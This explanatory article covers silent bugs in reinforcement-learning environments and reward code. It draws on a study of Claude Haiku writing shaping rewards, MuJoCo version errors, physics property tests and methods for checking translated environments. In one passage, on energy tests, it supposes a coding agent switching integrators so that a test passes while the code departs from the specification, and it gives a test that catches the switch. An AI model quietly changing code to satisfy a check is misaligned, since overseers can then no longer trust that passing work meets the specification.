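Mistakes do more harm in other tasks. *PPO bug*, a post on the forum of the software project Ray, describes a chain of three states. From A, the policy can stop and get nothing, or continue through B and C to an ending with a reward of 1. The user suspected that the training library ignored the value of any state whose next action ended the episode. B would then be worth 0 instead of $\gamma$, and continuing from A would look no better than stopping. The suspected mistake was in the library, but a wrong flag from the environment has the same effect. Another user, TheWill-Of-D, proposed adding the missing bootstrapping to a training library and reported the same issue in Stable-Baselines3, a popular library.

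A wrapper can also introduce the mistake. The GitHub user georgkruse (2025) stepped through an environment from the library Jumanji and found `terminated` set to true on ordinary steps and false on the last. Jumanji marks endings with a discount instead of a flag, and the discount is 1 while the episode continues. The wrapper may have copied that discount into `terminated`. A learning algorithm that used those flags would treat every ordinary step as the last, and so learn to maximise only the next reward.

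Error C compares the pole's angle in radians with 12, so the episode doesn't end when the pole falls. A policy that lets the pole hang for 500 steps has a discounted return of 99.3, the same as one that balances it, and hanging is easier because it is a stable position. The policy can now fail only if the cart runs off the track or the pole, whose hinge has no friction, spins nearly two full turns in one direction.

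### Rewards by Claude Haiku

Wang and colleagues studied how often coding models make such mistakes and whether they can correct them. They had Haiku write shaping rewards for nine tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds, and four MuJoCo robot tasks. The MiniGrid tasks give a reward only at the end, which a policy exploring at random seldom reaches. The function Haiku wrote could read a set of named fields, such as the policy's position and what it was carrying, and store information during an episode.

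The policies trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common learning algorithm) for 3,000 episodes on each MiniGrid task, with ten random seeds. In one condition, Haiku wrote the reward from a single prompt. In the other condition, called refinement, a policy first trained on the reward in a 500-episode trial. If the policy succeeded less than 95 per cent of the time, Haiku received its own code, the success rate, the average reward and any automatic warnings, and wrote a new version. Haiku could revise the reward up to three times before the full training run.

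Rewards written from a single prompt repeatedly had two kinds of mistake. The first is what Wang and colleagues call reward flooding, where small rewards on every step outweigh the reward for finishing, as in the circling example. The second is misreading the interface. Haiku used fields that the documentation didn't mention, or took the number for "turn left" to mean a movement to the left. By the researchers' own labels, misreadings were the more common mistake in MiniGrid and flooding was more common in the robot tasks. More rarely, bonuses were too small to have any effect.

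The automatic warnings follow simple rules:

- Average reward above 0.5 with success below 20 per cent: the policy may be collecting bonuses without doing the task.
- Average reward and success rate both below 0.1: the shaping may be too weak.
- Success stuck between 10 and 70 per cent after more than 1,000 episodes: learning has stalled. With trial runs of 500 episodes this rule could never apply.

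The table gives average success rates in the last 100 episodes, in per cent, for six of the nine grid tasks:

| Task | No shaping | One prompt | Refined | Written by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
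| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On two of the other three tasks, success stayed at or below 1 per cent in every condition. In three rows, a reward generated from a single prompt did worse than no shaping. In LavaGap and FourRooms, even the refined and human-written rewards did worse than no shaping, so shaping can hurt a task that the policy could partly learn without it.

The 58.3 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 is an average with a standard deviation of 47 points, so agents solved the task with some rewards and learned almost nothing with others. Wang and colleagues trained with every combination of five rewards and five seeds to separate the effect of the reward from the luck of training. The choice of reward accounted for 96 per cent of the variance, with an uncertainty range of 66 to 100 per cent.

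In the study, Haiku's first version of a reward for DoorKey-8×8 gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. At the study's discount factor of 0.99, holding the key for ever earns a total bonus of exactly 1, the same as the reward for finishing at once. The policy succeeded 29 per cent of the time in the trial run. Haiku then removed the bonus, and later versions reached 67 and 78 per cent in trial runs. The last version reached 99 per cent after full training.

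None of the three warnings could have triggered that first repair, because the 29 per cent success rate was above both limits and the trial run was too short for the third rule. But the refinement prompt also included a fixed list of common mistakes, beginning with an instruction not to add per-step bonuses.

### How much comes from the list?

Several control experiments separate the effect of that list from the effect of trying again. All the figures are for Haiku, in per cent:

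| Method | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One prompt | 58.3 | 31.2 |
| Best of three separate attempts | 92.3 | 60.1 |
| Refinement, numbers only | 68.6 | 11.5 |
| Refinement, numbers and fixed list | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Refinement, numbers, list and warnings | 97.6 | 86.7 |
| Fuller prompt with list, one attempt | 79.2 | 52.1 |
| Fuller prompt with list, refined | 94.6 | 46.5 |
| Fuller prompt with list, two candidates and two revisions | 98.4 | 61.7 |

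Neither more training nor a second attempt alone explains the gains. Policies without shaping reached only 4.7 and 12.9 per cent even when trained for 4,500 episodes, the total used for refinement. When Haiku received only the numbers and a request for something better, its results were little better than with one prompt on DoorKey-8×8 and worse on KeyCorridor.

Adding the list raised success by 19 points on DoorKey-8×8 and 59 on KeyCorridor, though only the KeyCorridor gain is clearly more than chance. Adding the warnings raised success by another 10 and 16 points, but both gains could be due to chance. Much of the second DoorKey gain came from a single seed, which reached 1 per cent with the list alone and 100 per cent with the warnings.

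The fuller prompt described every action and field and included the list from the start. With it, Haiku's first attempts scored about 21 points higher on both tasks, and refining them gave no reliable improvement. Wang and colleagues repeated this comparison with two stronger models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. With refinement, Opus 5 rose from 91.1 to 99.9 per cent on DoorKey-8×8 and from 84.2 to 99.9 per cent on KeyCorridor. DeepSeek V4 Pro already scored 99.5 per cent on the first task and rose from 62.7 to 77.9 per cent on the second. None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons.

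The 86.7 per cent for KeyCorridor also looks lucky. Wang and colleagues reran the standard procedure on that task in several side experiments, with three to five seeds each, and the averages ranged from 35 to 71 per cent. Trying several candidates and keeping the best did about as well as diagnosing one. Documenting the interface completely and listing the known mistakes in the first prompt is therefore the study's best-supported advice, and it also takes the least effort.

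With the fuller prompt, no accepted function used an undocumented field or an invalid action number. But this check would pass a function that treats action 0 as "forward" when it means "turn left", because 0 is a valid action number.

### False alarms

A warning rule is also code, and it can be wrong without raising an error. Two of the robot tasks, HalfCheetah (a two-dimensional runner) and Hopper (a one-legged robot), already give a reward on every step but don't define success, so the success flag was always false. Average returns were around 2,000 on HalfCheetah and 500 on Hopper, far above the first rule's limit of 0.5. High reward with zero success triggered the first warning in every round, and Haiku responded by removing parts of the reward that worked.

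On Hopper, refinement ended with a return of 525, while policies trained on the ordinary reward reached 882 with the same total number of episodes. Wang and colleagues then replaced the rule for these tasks with one that compares the two halves of the trial run and warns if the return has fallen by more than 10 per cent or has hardly changed. This stopped the false alarms, but the results were no better than those from a single prompt.

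The same rule may wrongly flag good rewards as flooding on the grid tasks. In a small test with three seeds, switching it off raised KeyCorridor from 71 to 100 per cent. A good reward with large one-time bonuses can easily average more than 0.5 before the policy has learned the last part of the task, and its numbers then look just like flooding.

### Errors in the standard robot tasks

People have made these mistakes too, even in code with far more readers than a generated environment is likely to have. Gymnasium's MuJoCo tasks first appeared in 2016, and the Farama Foundation estimates that hundreds if not thousands of academic papers have used them. Version 5 of the tasks, released with Gymnasium 1.0, corrected many errors.

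The bug in Inverted Pendulum, which gave the reward for staying upright even on the step where the pole fell, was widespread. The version histories on the Farama Foundation's pages for *Inverted Double Pendulum*, *Walker2D*, Ant (a four-legged robot) and Humanoid (a two-legged one) record the same bug. By default the episode ends when the robot falls, so the bug added one extra reward per fall, worth 1 in Walker2D and Ant, 5 in Humanoid and 10 in the double pendulum. That is small compared with the return of a trained policy. But early in training, when the algorithm predicts almost no future reward, a step that ended in a fall looked about as good as one that kept the robot upright. This is probably why the Farama Foundation found that learning was faster after the bug was fixed.

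Another error affected Ant and Humanoid, which are supposed to lose a little reward for hard contact with the ground. For a time, this penalty was always zero. In a GitHub thread about version 2, *[Question] Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2*, users discussed the simulator returning zeros for contact forces. One of them objected that the forces are part of the reward and shouldn't depend on which versions of the simulator and its Python interface are installed. In such a case, the reward formula can be correct while one of its inputs is wrong. Version 4 then left the penalty out of Humanoid and turned it off by default in Ant. Version 5 restored it in both.

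In versions 2, 3 and 4 of Walker2D, the left foot had a friction of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Version 2 dates from 2018 and version 4 came after MuJoCo became open source in 2022, so the mismatch lasted at least four years, and policies learned to walk despite it.

Some of the numbers that people use to find mistakes were also wrong. In Ant, the field that should report the penalty for large actions sometimes held the contact penalty. Reported positions lagged by one simulation step. These errors don't affect a policy that never sees those fields, but they would mislead an engineer or a system like Eureka that sends the parts of the reward back to a language model.

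Correcting an environment changes the task, which can make old and new results hard to compare. According to Farama Foundation's *MuJoCo*, version 4 remains available so that researchers can reproduce old results, and training performance differs between versions 4 and 5 on most tasks, though HalfCheetah behaves identically. A version number isn't always enough to identify a task. Gym release 0.21 slightly changed the robot model in versions 2 and 3 of Humanoid without changing their version numbers, and results from before and after that release aren't comparable. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* (2026) list a more recent correction, a new version of the Taxi task in April, made because its rain setting "previously did not behave as documented".

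### What a training curve reveals

Engineers usually judge training by plotting the average return over time. Under reward flooding, this curve can look excellent because the policy is collecting more and more reward. They could expose the problem by also plotting a measure that doesn't depend on the reward, such as how often the policy reaches the goal, which would stay near zero. The success check behind that measure is also code and needs its own tests.

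The second measure must also be independent of the mistake. For cart-pole, episode length would not work under error C, because the faulty termination rule determines it. A separate count of the steps on which the pole is within 12 degrees of upright would show the fault immediately.

The start of a training curve is often more informative than its end. With gravity reversed (error A), even a policy that ignores its observations can last for hundreds of steps, so an untrained policy is likely to start with a suspiciously high score. A score above 500, the highest possible total here, would also prove that something is wrong. Error D may not show in the score at all, but many algorithms can also report their value estimates, and for a well-balanced pole these would settle near 83 instead of the 100 that the specification implies.

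Low curves are harder to interpret. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Hopper's ordinary reward gave a return of 453 after 1,000 episodes and 882 after 1,600, so an engineer who stopped at 1,000 might have blamed the reward when the agent only needed more training. Repeating the run with new seeds may not expose a bad reward either, because it can give similar results every time. When Wang and colleagues trained ten times on one of Haiku's rewards for DoorKey-8×8, the results had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, compared with 47.5 across ten different rewards.

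With a pole twice the right length (error B), the curve would probably climb to 500 and stay there, although the policy would have learned to balance the wrong pole. An engineer could spot the difference only by knowing what the curve for the right pole looks like.

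## How can physics be tested without a second implementation?

A tester who has a specification but no trusted program can't look up where the pole should be after 200 steps. *Perceptual Self-Reflection in Agentic Physics Simulation Code Generation* (2026) calls this problem the "oracle gap", where an oracle is whatever gives a tester the right answer. Ordinary software tests are little help. According to *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025), existing tests for programs built on physics engines mostly look for crashes.

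Physical laws can partly replace a second implementation. For example, a tumbling box can't gain energy without a push, and a property test can check this without knowing the box's exact path. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023) tested four physics engines against two such laws. One is that two different starting states can't lead to the same final state under the same forces, and the other concerns the gradients that these engines compute for learning. The study ran 10,000 inputs for each of eight combinations of engine and scene. In total, 5,932 inputs gave wrong results without crashing, and a little over 20 caused crashes. The engines included Google's Brax and NVIDIA's Warp, so an environment can inherit silent errors even from professional software.

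The two laws contain no physical constants, so code with error A (gravity with the wrong sign) or error B (a pole twice the right length) would satisfy both. Detecting these errors requires laws that include numerical values.

### Falling, sliding and colliding bodies

A dropped body follows

$$z(t) = z_0 + v_0 t - \tfrac{1}{2} g t^2.$$

The test drops a body, fits a parabola to the recorded heights, and compares the fitted acceleration with $g$. It catches gravity that is missing, reversed, or in centimetres where the program expects metres. Comparing heights directly is less reliable because they depend on the integration method. Explicit Euler integration moves the body with its old velocity, so with a step of 0.02 s, a correct program shows a dropped ball falling 1.176 m in half a second instead of 1.225 m, which is 4 per cent short. The fitted acceleration is still exactly 9.8 m/s².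 The test can't detect a wrong mass, because mass doesn't affect how a body falls without air resistance, and it doesn't apply with air resistance or after the body lands.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PhysCodeBench*, a benchmark of generated simulation code (by a different Xie from the one behind Text2Reward), use this test with a tolerance of 5 per cent. They also check a block on a slope, which should accelerate at

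$$a = g(\sin\alpha - \mu\cos\alpha),$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle of the slope and $\mu$ the friction coefficient. At 30 degrees with $\mu = 0.2$ this gives 3.2 m/s², and code that leaves out friction gives 4.9. Friction rules out energy conservation, but it still allows a test as long as the tester knows the coefficient and the block is sliding. On a slope with $\tan\alpha$ below $\mu$, a block at rest should simply stay there.

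For collisions the law is conservation of momentum. The test adds up mass times velocity over all the bodies and requires

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta p \rVert}{\lVert p_0 \rVert} \le 0.05,$$

where $p_0$ is the total before the collision and $\Delta p$ the change. Code that pushes one body without pushing the other back fails. Gravity, the ground and motors all change the total, so Xie and colleagues measure it only over the short interval around the collision. The ratio also breaks down when two equal balls meet head-on, because $p_0$ is then zero and the tester has to divide by something else, such as the momentum of one ball.

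Conservation of momentum doesn't determine how fast the bodies separate after a collision. In one of the faulty programs Xie and colleagues collected, the coefficient of restitution (the speed after a bounce divided by the speed before) was 1.4, so the ball bounced higher every time. An energy check catches this. They require elastic collisions to keep at least 95 per cent of the kinetic energy, and inelastic ones to lose an amount within a range set for the scene.

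Solid bodies also shouldn't overlap. The test computes the signed distance between each pair of bodies, which is negative when they overlap, and requires it to stay above a small negative tolerance. This catches a cup that starts inside a table, or a floor with its collisions switched off. It can miss a fast body that passes through a thin one between steps. A ball of radius 0.04 m moving at 10 m/s covers 0.2 m in a step of 0.02 s, so it can pass through a wall 0.1 m thick without overlapping it at the end of any step. A further test should check which side of the wall the ball is on.

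Physics tests need a nonzero tolerance because engines approximate contact. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) explains that MuJoCo solves a softened version of the contact problem, which can produce unphysical effects when bodies slip. The paper also explains that the Bullet engine may stop at an intermediate answer when it reaches its iteration limit.

### The mass matrix

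For bodies connected by joints, the mass matrix $H$ relates forces to accelerations, and the kinetic energy is $\tfrac{1}{2}\dot q^\top H \dot q$, where $\dot q$ lists the joint velocities. In cart-pole,

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} M & m l\cos\theta \\ m l\cos\theta & \tfrac{4}{3} m l^2 \end{pmatrix},$$

with $M$ the mass of cart and pole together, $m$ the mass of the pole and $l$ its half-length. The matrix must be symmetric. It must also be positive definite, which means that any motion at all has positive kinetic energy. A test computes $H$ at many poses, compares it with its transpose, and attempts a Cholesky factorisation, which succeeds only if a symmetric matrix is positive definite.

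This test catches mistakes in hand-derived equations, but sometimes only for certain masses. Suppose the author writes 1/3, the value for a rod turning about its middle, instead of 4/3, the value for a rod turning about its end. The determinant of $H$ becomes $m l^2(M/3 - m\cos^2\theta)$. With the specified masses, the determinant stays positive and the code passes. If the pole is as heavy as the cart, the determinant is negative near upright, and pushing the cart would accelerate it in the wrong direction. Engineers often vary the masses during training so that a policy can handle different robots, and the test should cover the same range of masses.

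Errors A and B both pass, because gravity doesn't appear in $H$ and the matrix for a pole of the wrong length is still a valid mass matrix.

### Energy

The total energy of the cart-pole is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}M\dot x^2 + m l\,\dot x\,\dot\theta\cos\theta + \tfrac{2}{3}m l^2\dot\theta^2 + m g l\cos\theta.$$

Without pushes or friction, $E$ should stay constant. A policy does push, and most robots have damped joints, so the more useful law is the power balance. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael (2026), in *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants*, write it as

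$$\frac{dE}{dt} = u^\top\dot q - \dot q^\top D\,\dot q,$$

where $u$ holds the motor forces and $D$ the damping coefficients. In cart-pole the right-hand side is just the force on the cart times the cart's velocity.

To use the law, a tester has to calculate energy from power over each time step, and the method affects the accuracy. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tried to recover damping coefficients from simulated motion of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint. When they averaged the power at the start and end of each step, they got clear answers in 14 of 15 settings, with errors of at most 0.33 per cent. Using only the power at the start gave clear answers in 2 of 15, and the damping was wrong by as much as 96 per cent.

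The integrator can also violate energy conservation. With the cart fixed and the pole hanging down, explicit Euler increases the energy of a small swing over one period by about 62 per cent at the specified time step of 0.02 s, 5 per cent at 0.002 s and 0.5 per cent at 0.0002 s. A correct cart-pole program would therefore fail an energy test at the specified step.

A coding agent that has to make such a test pass could switch to semi-implicit Euler, which updates positions with the new velocities and keeps the energy of the swing within narrow bounds. The physics would arguably be better, but the code would no longer match the specification. A simpler test detects the switch by checking that each new position equals the old position plus 0.02 times the old velocity, which is true under explicit Euler whatever the policy does. The same test also detects observations in the wrong order.

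Energy and momentum drift in established engines too. *Dojo* (2022) simulates a humanoid floating freely in space, using both MuJoCo and its own engine, whose integrator is designed for conservation. MuJoCo's energy and momentum drifted in every setting. Dojo kept momentum constant to machine precision, and its energy oscillated within bounds that shrank with the time step. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) reports larger errors for position-based dynamics, a fast method that doesn't conserve momentum and so accumulates "ghost forces" over time.

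Contact is harder to deal with. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael leave out walking and running robots because motors add energy, joints lose it, and the ground pushes back abruptly at each step. They ran their search for exact laws on Hopper and HalfCheetah only to confirm that it found none. An engineer can still test the parts of such a robot separately, for instance by dropping it with its motors off or checking the limits of a single joint. (The next section describes an experiment with component tests on HalfCheetah.)

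### Smaller time steps

As the time step shrinks, a simulation should settle on one answer, at a rate that depends on the integrator. For a method of order $p$, the error is roughly proportional to $h^p$, where $h$ is the step. A tester runs the same motion with steps $h$, $h/2$ and $h/4$ and computes

$$\frac{s_h - s_{h/2}}{s_{h/2} - s_{h/4}} \approx 2^p,$$

where $s_h$ is a result such as the final angle. The ratio should approach 2 for Euler and 16 for the fourth-order Runge-Kutta method that Acrobot uses.

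A cart-pole is released at rest with the pole 5 degrees from upright and no force on the cart. Under the linear approximation, simulations with time steps of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 s give angles of 12.01, 12.37 and 12.56 degrees after 0.4 s. The exact solution of the linear equations is 12.75 degrees. The differences between successive simulated angles are 0.36 and 0.19 degrees, a ratio of about 1.9.

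Rerunning a simulation with smaller time steps and checking that the results converge can expose mistakes in the numerical method, such as a line that still uses the old step of 0.02. Simulations with wrong equations also converge, but to the wrong motion, so the test can't catch them. In chaotic systems, the run has to be short because rounding differences grow quickly. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that they grew tenfold every 32 steps in a double pendulum on a cart.

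With a ready-made engine, the test mainly shows whether the chosen time step is small enough. *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that in one robot scene MuJoCo gave valid results with steps of up to 3 milliseconds, PyBullet up to 7 and Webots up to 48. These limits depend on the scene and the solver settings, so they can't be used to rank the engines in general.

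### Tests for the cart-pole

The earlier test for error A averages the pole's accelerations from a left and a right push. Because acceleration is linear in the force, this average is exactly the acceleration without a push. With the pole at 5 degrees, it should be 1.37 rad/s² away from upright. Checking the first step is enough, and it is safer than waiting for the pole to fall, because Euler integration adds energy that would eventually carry even a pole with error A past 12 degrees.

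Error B passes if the test checks only the direction. A better test is to time a swing. With the cart fixed, the hanging pole is a pendulum. Its moment of inertia about the hinge is $\tfrac{4}{3}ml^2$, and gravity pulls it back with a torque of about $mgl\varphi$ at a small angle $\varphi$ from vertical. Therefore

$$\ddot\varphi = -\frac{3g}{4l}\,\varphi, \qquad T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{4l}{3g}}.$$

For $l = 0.5$ m the period $T$ is 1.64 s, and for $l = 1$ m it is 2.32 s. The program has no option to fix the cart in place, but a tester can set the cart's mass to a million kilograms and ignore the termination flag, which a hanging pole triggers immediately.

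The table also includes a momentum test and two energy tests. One push of 10 N for 0.02 s should add 0.2 kg m/s to the horizontal momentum, $M\dot x + m l\dot\theta\cos\theta$. The energy tests release the pole from horizontal with the cart fixed, and use very small time steps so that the energy drift from Euler integration is negligible. They compare the initial energy with the energy when the pole first passes vertical.

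| Test | Correct | Error A | Error B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration at 5° (rad/s²) | 1.37, away from upright | 1.37, towards upright | 0.69, away from upright |
| Period of a small swing | 1.64 s | none, the pole rises | 2.32 s |
| Momentum after one push (kg m/s) | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.207 |
| Energy change, specified formula (J) | 0 | +0.980 | −0.245 |
| Energy change, formula that matches the faulty physics (J) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

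The last row shows how an energy conservation test can miss both errors. A simulation with reversed gravity or a two-metre pole still conserves energy if the energy formula contains the same error, so the test works only if the formula and its constants come from the specification. A tester who imports the variable `HALF` from the faulty program computes the energy of the longer pole and finds nothing wrong. An author who thought the angle was measured from the hanging position could make error A, then write the potential energy with the same wrong sign, and the test would pass.

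Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael rely on a faulty program conserving its own version of energy. They use recorded motion to work out which quantity the suspect program conserves, then find which single constant in the specified formula would have to change to match it. They planted 15 faults in their own versions of Acrobot and Reacher, a two-link arm. Seven were wrong constants, such as a link mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0, and the method identified the right constant and its value every time. For error B, it should return a half-length of 1.0 m. The method needs nearly noise-free data, which a simulator can supply but a real robot can't. *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (2026) instead checks the equations in the code directly, so it belongs with audits against a specification.

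None of these physics tests detects error C (an angle limit in the wrong units) or error D (the time limit reported as termination), because neither error changes the motion. Detecting them requires tests of the episode rules, such as placing the pole at 13 degrees and checking that the episode terminates.

### How tight should a tolerance be?

A tolerance has to be larger than the numerical error of a correct program and smaller than the effect of the mistakes the test should catch. A tolerance of 5 per cent works well for the swing test, because the time step makes the timing accurate only to about 1 per cent and Euler integration lengthens the period by another 0.2 per cent, while error B lengthens it by 41 per cent.

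The same tolerance would be too loose for the momentum test, where error B changes the result by only 3.7 per cent and would pass. A pole that starts at rest doesn't change its angle during the first step, so the correct program's momentum is accurate to within rounding, and the tester can require agreement to nine digits.

Sometimes no tolerance on energy drift can separate correct code from faulty code. Gymnasium's Acrobot uses a time step of 0.2 s, at which the correct program's energy drifts by 0.36 per cent. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael found that this drift hid even a 30 per cent error in a link's mass. With a step of 0.05 s, the drift fell to about four parts in a million, and their test could detect an error of 0.1 per cent. In such cases, the tester should use a smaller step for the test and keep the original step for training.

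A tolerance can also be too tight. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael's statistical test compares the size of the violations in two programs. Without a lower limit, it picked up differences in the seventeenth digit and, on Acrobot, raised false alarms in 10.2 per cent of comparisons between identical programs. They set the limit at $10^{-8}$, because Gymnasium stores its classic control observations with only about seven or eight digits, and then had no false alarms in 500 noise-free comparisons.

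### PhysCodeBench

PhysCodeBench uses property tests to measure how well models write simulations from a description. It has 1,000 training examples and 200 test examples, which cover rigid bodies (410), soft bodies (310), fluids (275) and mechanics (205). Each example pairs an instruction, such as to simulate a cloth falling over a sphere, with a program for Genesis, a physics engine released in December 2024.

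Xie and colleagues had several models write programs for 1,400 instructions. At least one first draft ran without an error for 64.2 per cent of the instructions, but a draft also showed the intended scene for only 430 of them (30.7 per cent). So for about a third of the instructions, the models produced code that ran but none that showed the intended scene. Experts then repaired the programs in up to three rounds, which brought the number of usable examples to 1,120, and wrote another 80 themselves. The most common reasons for a repair were wrong use of the engine's functions (43 per cent) and wrong physical parameters (29 per cent). Experts spent about 1,280 hours on the project, mostly on validation.

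Experts wrote 436 assertions for the 200 test instructions. Each assertion is a short program that checks one measurable fact, such as whether a ball dropped on a trampoline first rebounds to between 0.6 and 0.95 of its drop height. The experts worked from the instruction alone, without seeing any implementation, and a second expert reviewed each assertion. This helps avoid tests that repeat the code's mistakes, which can happen when the same author writes both. The expert-written reference programs passed 98.6 per cent of the assertions and failed about six. In those cases, either the program or the assertion could be wrong.

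The conservation checks (momentum, free fall or slope, and energy in elastic and inelastic collisions) cover 102 of the test instructions. Results in per cent:

| System | Assertions passed | Conservation checks passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.8 | 35.3 |
| One fine-tuned model | 32.1 | 42.2 |
| Xie and colleagues' full system | 70.6 | 81.4 |
| Expert references | 98.6 | – |

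Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the models without extra training, ahead of GPT-4o at 21.6 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Pro at 19.7. The full system uses three copies of an open model with 32 billion parameters, all trained on data from the benchmark. One copy writes the code, one repairs code that fails to run, and one adjusts the physical parameters. Comparing the full system with the other models therefore shows the value of training for this kind of task more than it shows that the system is better in general.

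The assertion column counts a program that doesn't run as failing every assertion, whereas the conservation column includes only programs that ran. Claude earned 17 of the 50 points for running and saving a video. Running was worth 25 points, all or nothing, and the video file was worth up to 25, so at most 68 per cent of its programs ran. If crashed programs earned nothing for the file, at least 34 per cent ran, and those that ran passed roughly 35 to 70 per cent of their assertions. Much of the gap between 23.8 and 100 therefore comes from code that didn't run, which is the easier problem to notice and fix.

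The conservation checks give clearer evidence of wrong physics. Those of Claude's programs that ran failed about two thirds of the checks. Some failures might come from the engine's own drift, which can't be ruled out without a pass rate for the expert references. But the full system passed 81.4 per cent of the checks on the same engine, so drift can't explain most of Claude's failures.

Genesis was newer than some of the models, which might have put them at a disadvantage, so Xie and colleagues wrote MuJoCo versions of 120 test instructions. Claude passed 20.1 per cent of the assertions in MuJoCo, so an unfamiliar engine is not the main explanation for its low score. Their own system passed 63.4 per cent after it was given 250 examples of translation between the engines.

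As in other repair loops, code with a silent error never reaches the repair model. Xie and colleagues say that their checks can detect such errors but don't yet send them back for repair.

### Newer models

The models that Xie and colleagues tested without extra training date from 2024 and early 2025, and the best current models do much better on at least some of this work. In *GPUPhysBench* (September 2026), coding agents turned 50 complete numerical specifications into simulation code for graphics processors. Agents using Opus and GPT models passed every numerical check on all 50 tasks. Those using Gemini and GLM models passed 88 per cent, DeepSeek 86 per cent and Qwen 52 per cent.

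Results are worse when the agent has to work out the physics. *WorldSolver* (October 2026) gives agents descriptions of physical phenomena instead of numerical specifications. Across its 168 tasks, many agents struggled to submit a program that ran within the time limit, and fewer produced one that was both physically plausible and visually faithful. *PhySimCode* (October 2026) starts from videos of physics experiments and gives separate scores for whether the code runs and whether the model estimated the physical parameters to within 20 per cent.

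These benchmarks differ in too many ways to compare directly, but a complete specification probably explains part of the difference in results. The cart-pole specification, which gives the masses, half-length and integrator, resembles the tasks on which the best agents made no mistakes. A request for "a pole-balancing task" leaves the model to choose those details, so a property test has no specified half-length to check the code against.

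## How is generated code compared with a reference implementation?

A reference implementation is a trusted program for the same environment, so a tester can use it to get the correct output at every step. Coding agents often have one because their job is to translate it. Many environments are too slow for training, and a version rewritten for graphics processors (GPUs) can be thousands of times faster. Pokémon Showdown, for example, is a battle simulator built for people to play online. Researchers who connected several copies of it to a learning algorithm got only 681 steps per second.

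In 2026 a team at Princeton University published a method for translating environments. A coding agent rewrites the environment, tests at four levels compare the new version with the original, and the agent repairs whatever fails. The team translated five environments and reported that policies scored equivalently in the old and new versions of all five, but some of its published figures don't support that conclusion.

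### Exact agreement and agreement within a tolerance

Suppose that two programs start in the same state, receive the same actions and use the same random numbers. Let $y_t$ stand for everything the reference returns at step $t$ (the observation, the reward and the end-of-episode flags), and $y'_t$ for the output of the new program. The programs are exactly equivalent if

$$y'_t = y_t$$

at every step, for every start and every sequence of actions. This standard suits games, whose states consist mostly of whole numbers. Physics code works with rounded decimals, and GPU programs often keep about seven digits where the original keeps sixteen. For these the usual requirement is

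$$|y'_t - y_t| \le \varepsilon$$

for each number, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance, while the flags should still be equal. Nobody can try every sequence of actions, so a tester takes a sample. The Princeton team used 100 episodes per environment.

Two programs given the same random seed can still produce different chance events if they use different random number generators. If one program draws an extra number early in a battle, every later chance event can also differ. pkmn, a group that is writing a fast Pokémon battle engine by hand, offers an option to fix the whole sequence of random numbers in advance, so a tester can make chance events come out the same in both programs.

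### Component, interaction, rollout and transfer tests

The Princeton team splits the reference into modules, ideally of 100 to 500 lines. For each module, the agent receives the original source code, the functions the new version must provide, and the constraints of the new language. The agent translates the module and writes tests for it.

These component tests form the first level. The team calls them property tests, but many check exact answers recorded from the reference. The agent's own misunderstandings can't affect these recorded answers. For instance, adding 1 to 255 in the Game Boy's processor must give 0 and set both the zero flag and the carry flag. Other tests check laws, such as the symmetry of the mass matrix.

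The second level tests how modules interact. When the Game Boy's processor executes an instruction that takes 12 clock cycles, the graphics unit must also advance by 12 cycles. The two modules can get out of sync even if each passes its own tests, and this was the most common fault during this translation.

Rollout comparison, the third level, runs both complete programs with the same seeds and actions and compares every step. If they disagree, the agent is shown where they first diverged, what each program returned and the last matching state. In the team's sample prompt for this repair, 847 frames match exactly and then a single pixel differs. The agent has to find the cause, correct it and add a component or interaction test that would have caught it.

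The last level is the policy transfer test, which trains a policy in one program and measures its score in the other. If $J_E(\pi)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in environment $E$, the test estimates

$$J_{\text{new}}(\pi) - J_{\text{ref}}(\pi).$$

A trained policy reaches states that scripted or random actions may never reach, so this test can expose differences that the rollouts missed. But it gives only one number per policy, and opposite errors can cancel out in an average.

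The four cart-pole errors show how the last two levels differ. The table covers the case where the standard program is the reference, the rollouts use random pushes, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001. The entries follow from the equations and from what a policy is likely to learn.

| Error | Rollout comparison | Policy trained in the faulty program, scored in the reference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: gravity reversed | differs within the first few steps | probably drops the pole quickly |
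| B: pole twice the right length | differs at the first step | probably still scores 500 |
| C: angle limit in the wrong units | differs when the pole passes 12 degrees | scores low if it learned to let the pole hang |
| D: time limit reported as termination | no difference, because the pole falls long before step 500 | scores 500 |

The result of a transfer test can depend on which implementation the policy is trained in. A policy trained in the reference keeps the pole within 12 degrees, where a program with error C behaves correctly, so the policy scores 500 in both. The test can reveal error C only if the policy is trained in the faulty program.

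Even a 500-step rollout can fail to reveal Error D. To catch it, a tester has to compare `terminated` and `truncated` separately, but some interfaces don't provide both. The Princeton team's environments, written in JAX (a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs), return a single `done` flag, as Gym used to.

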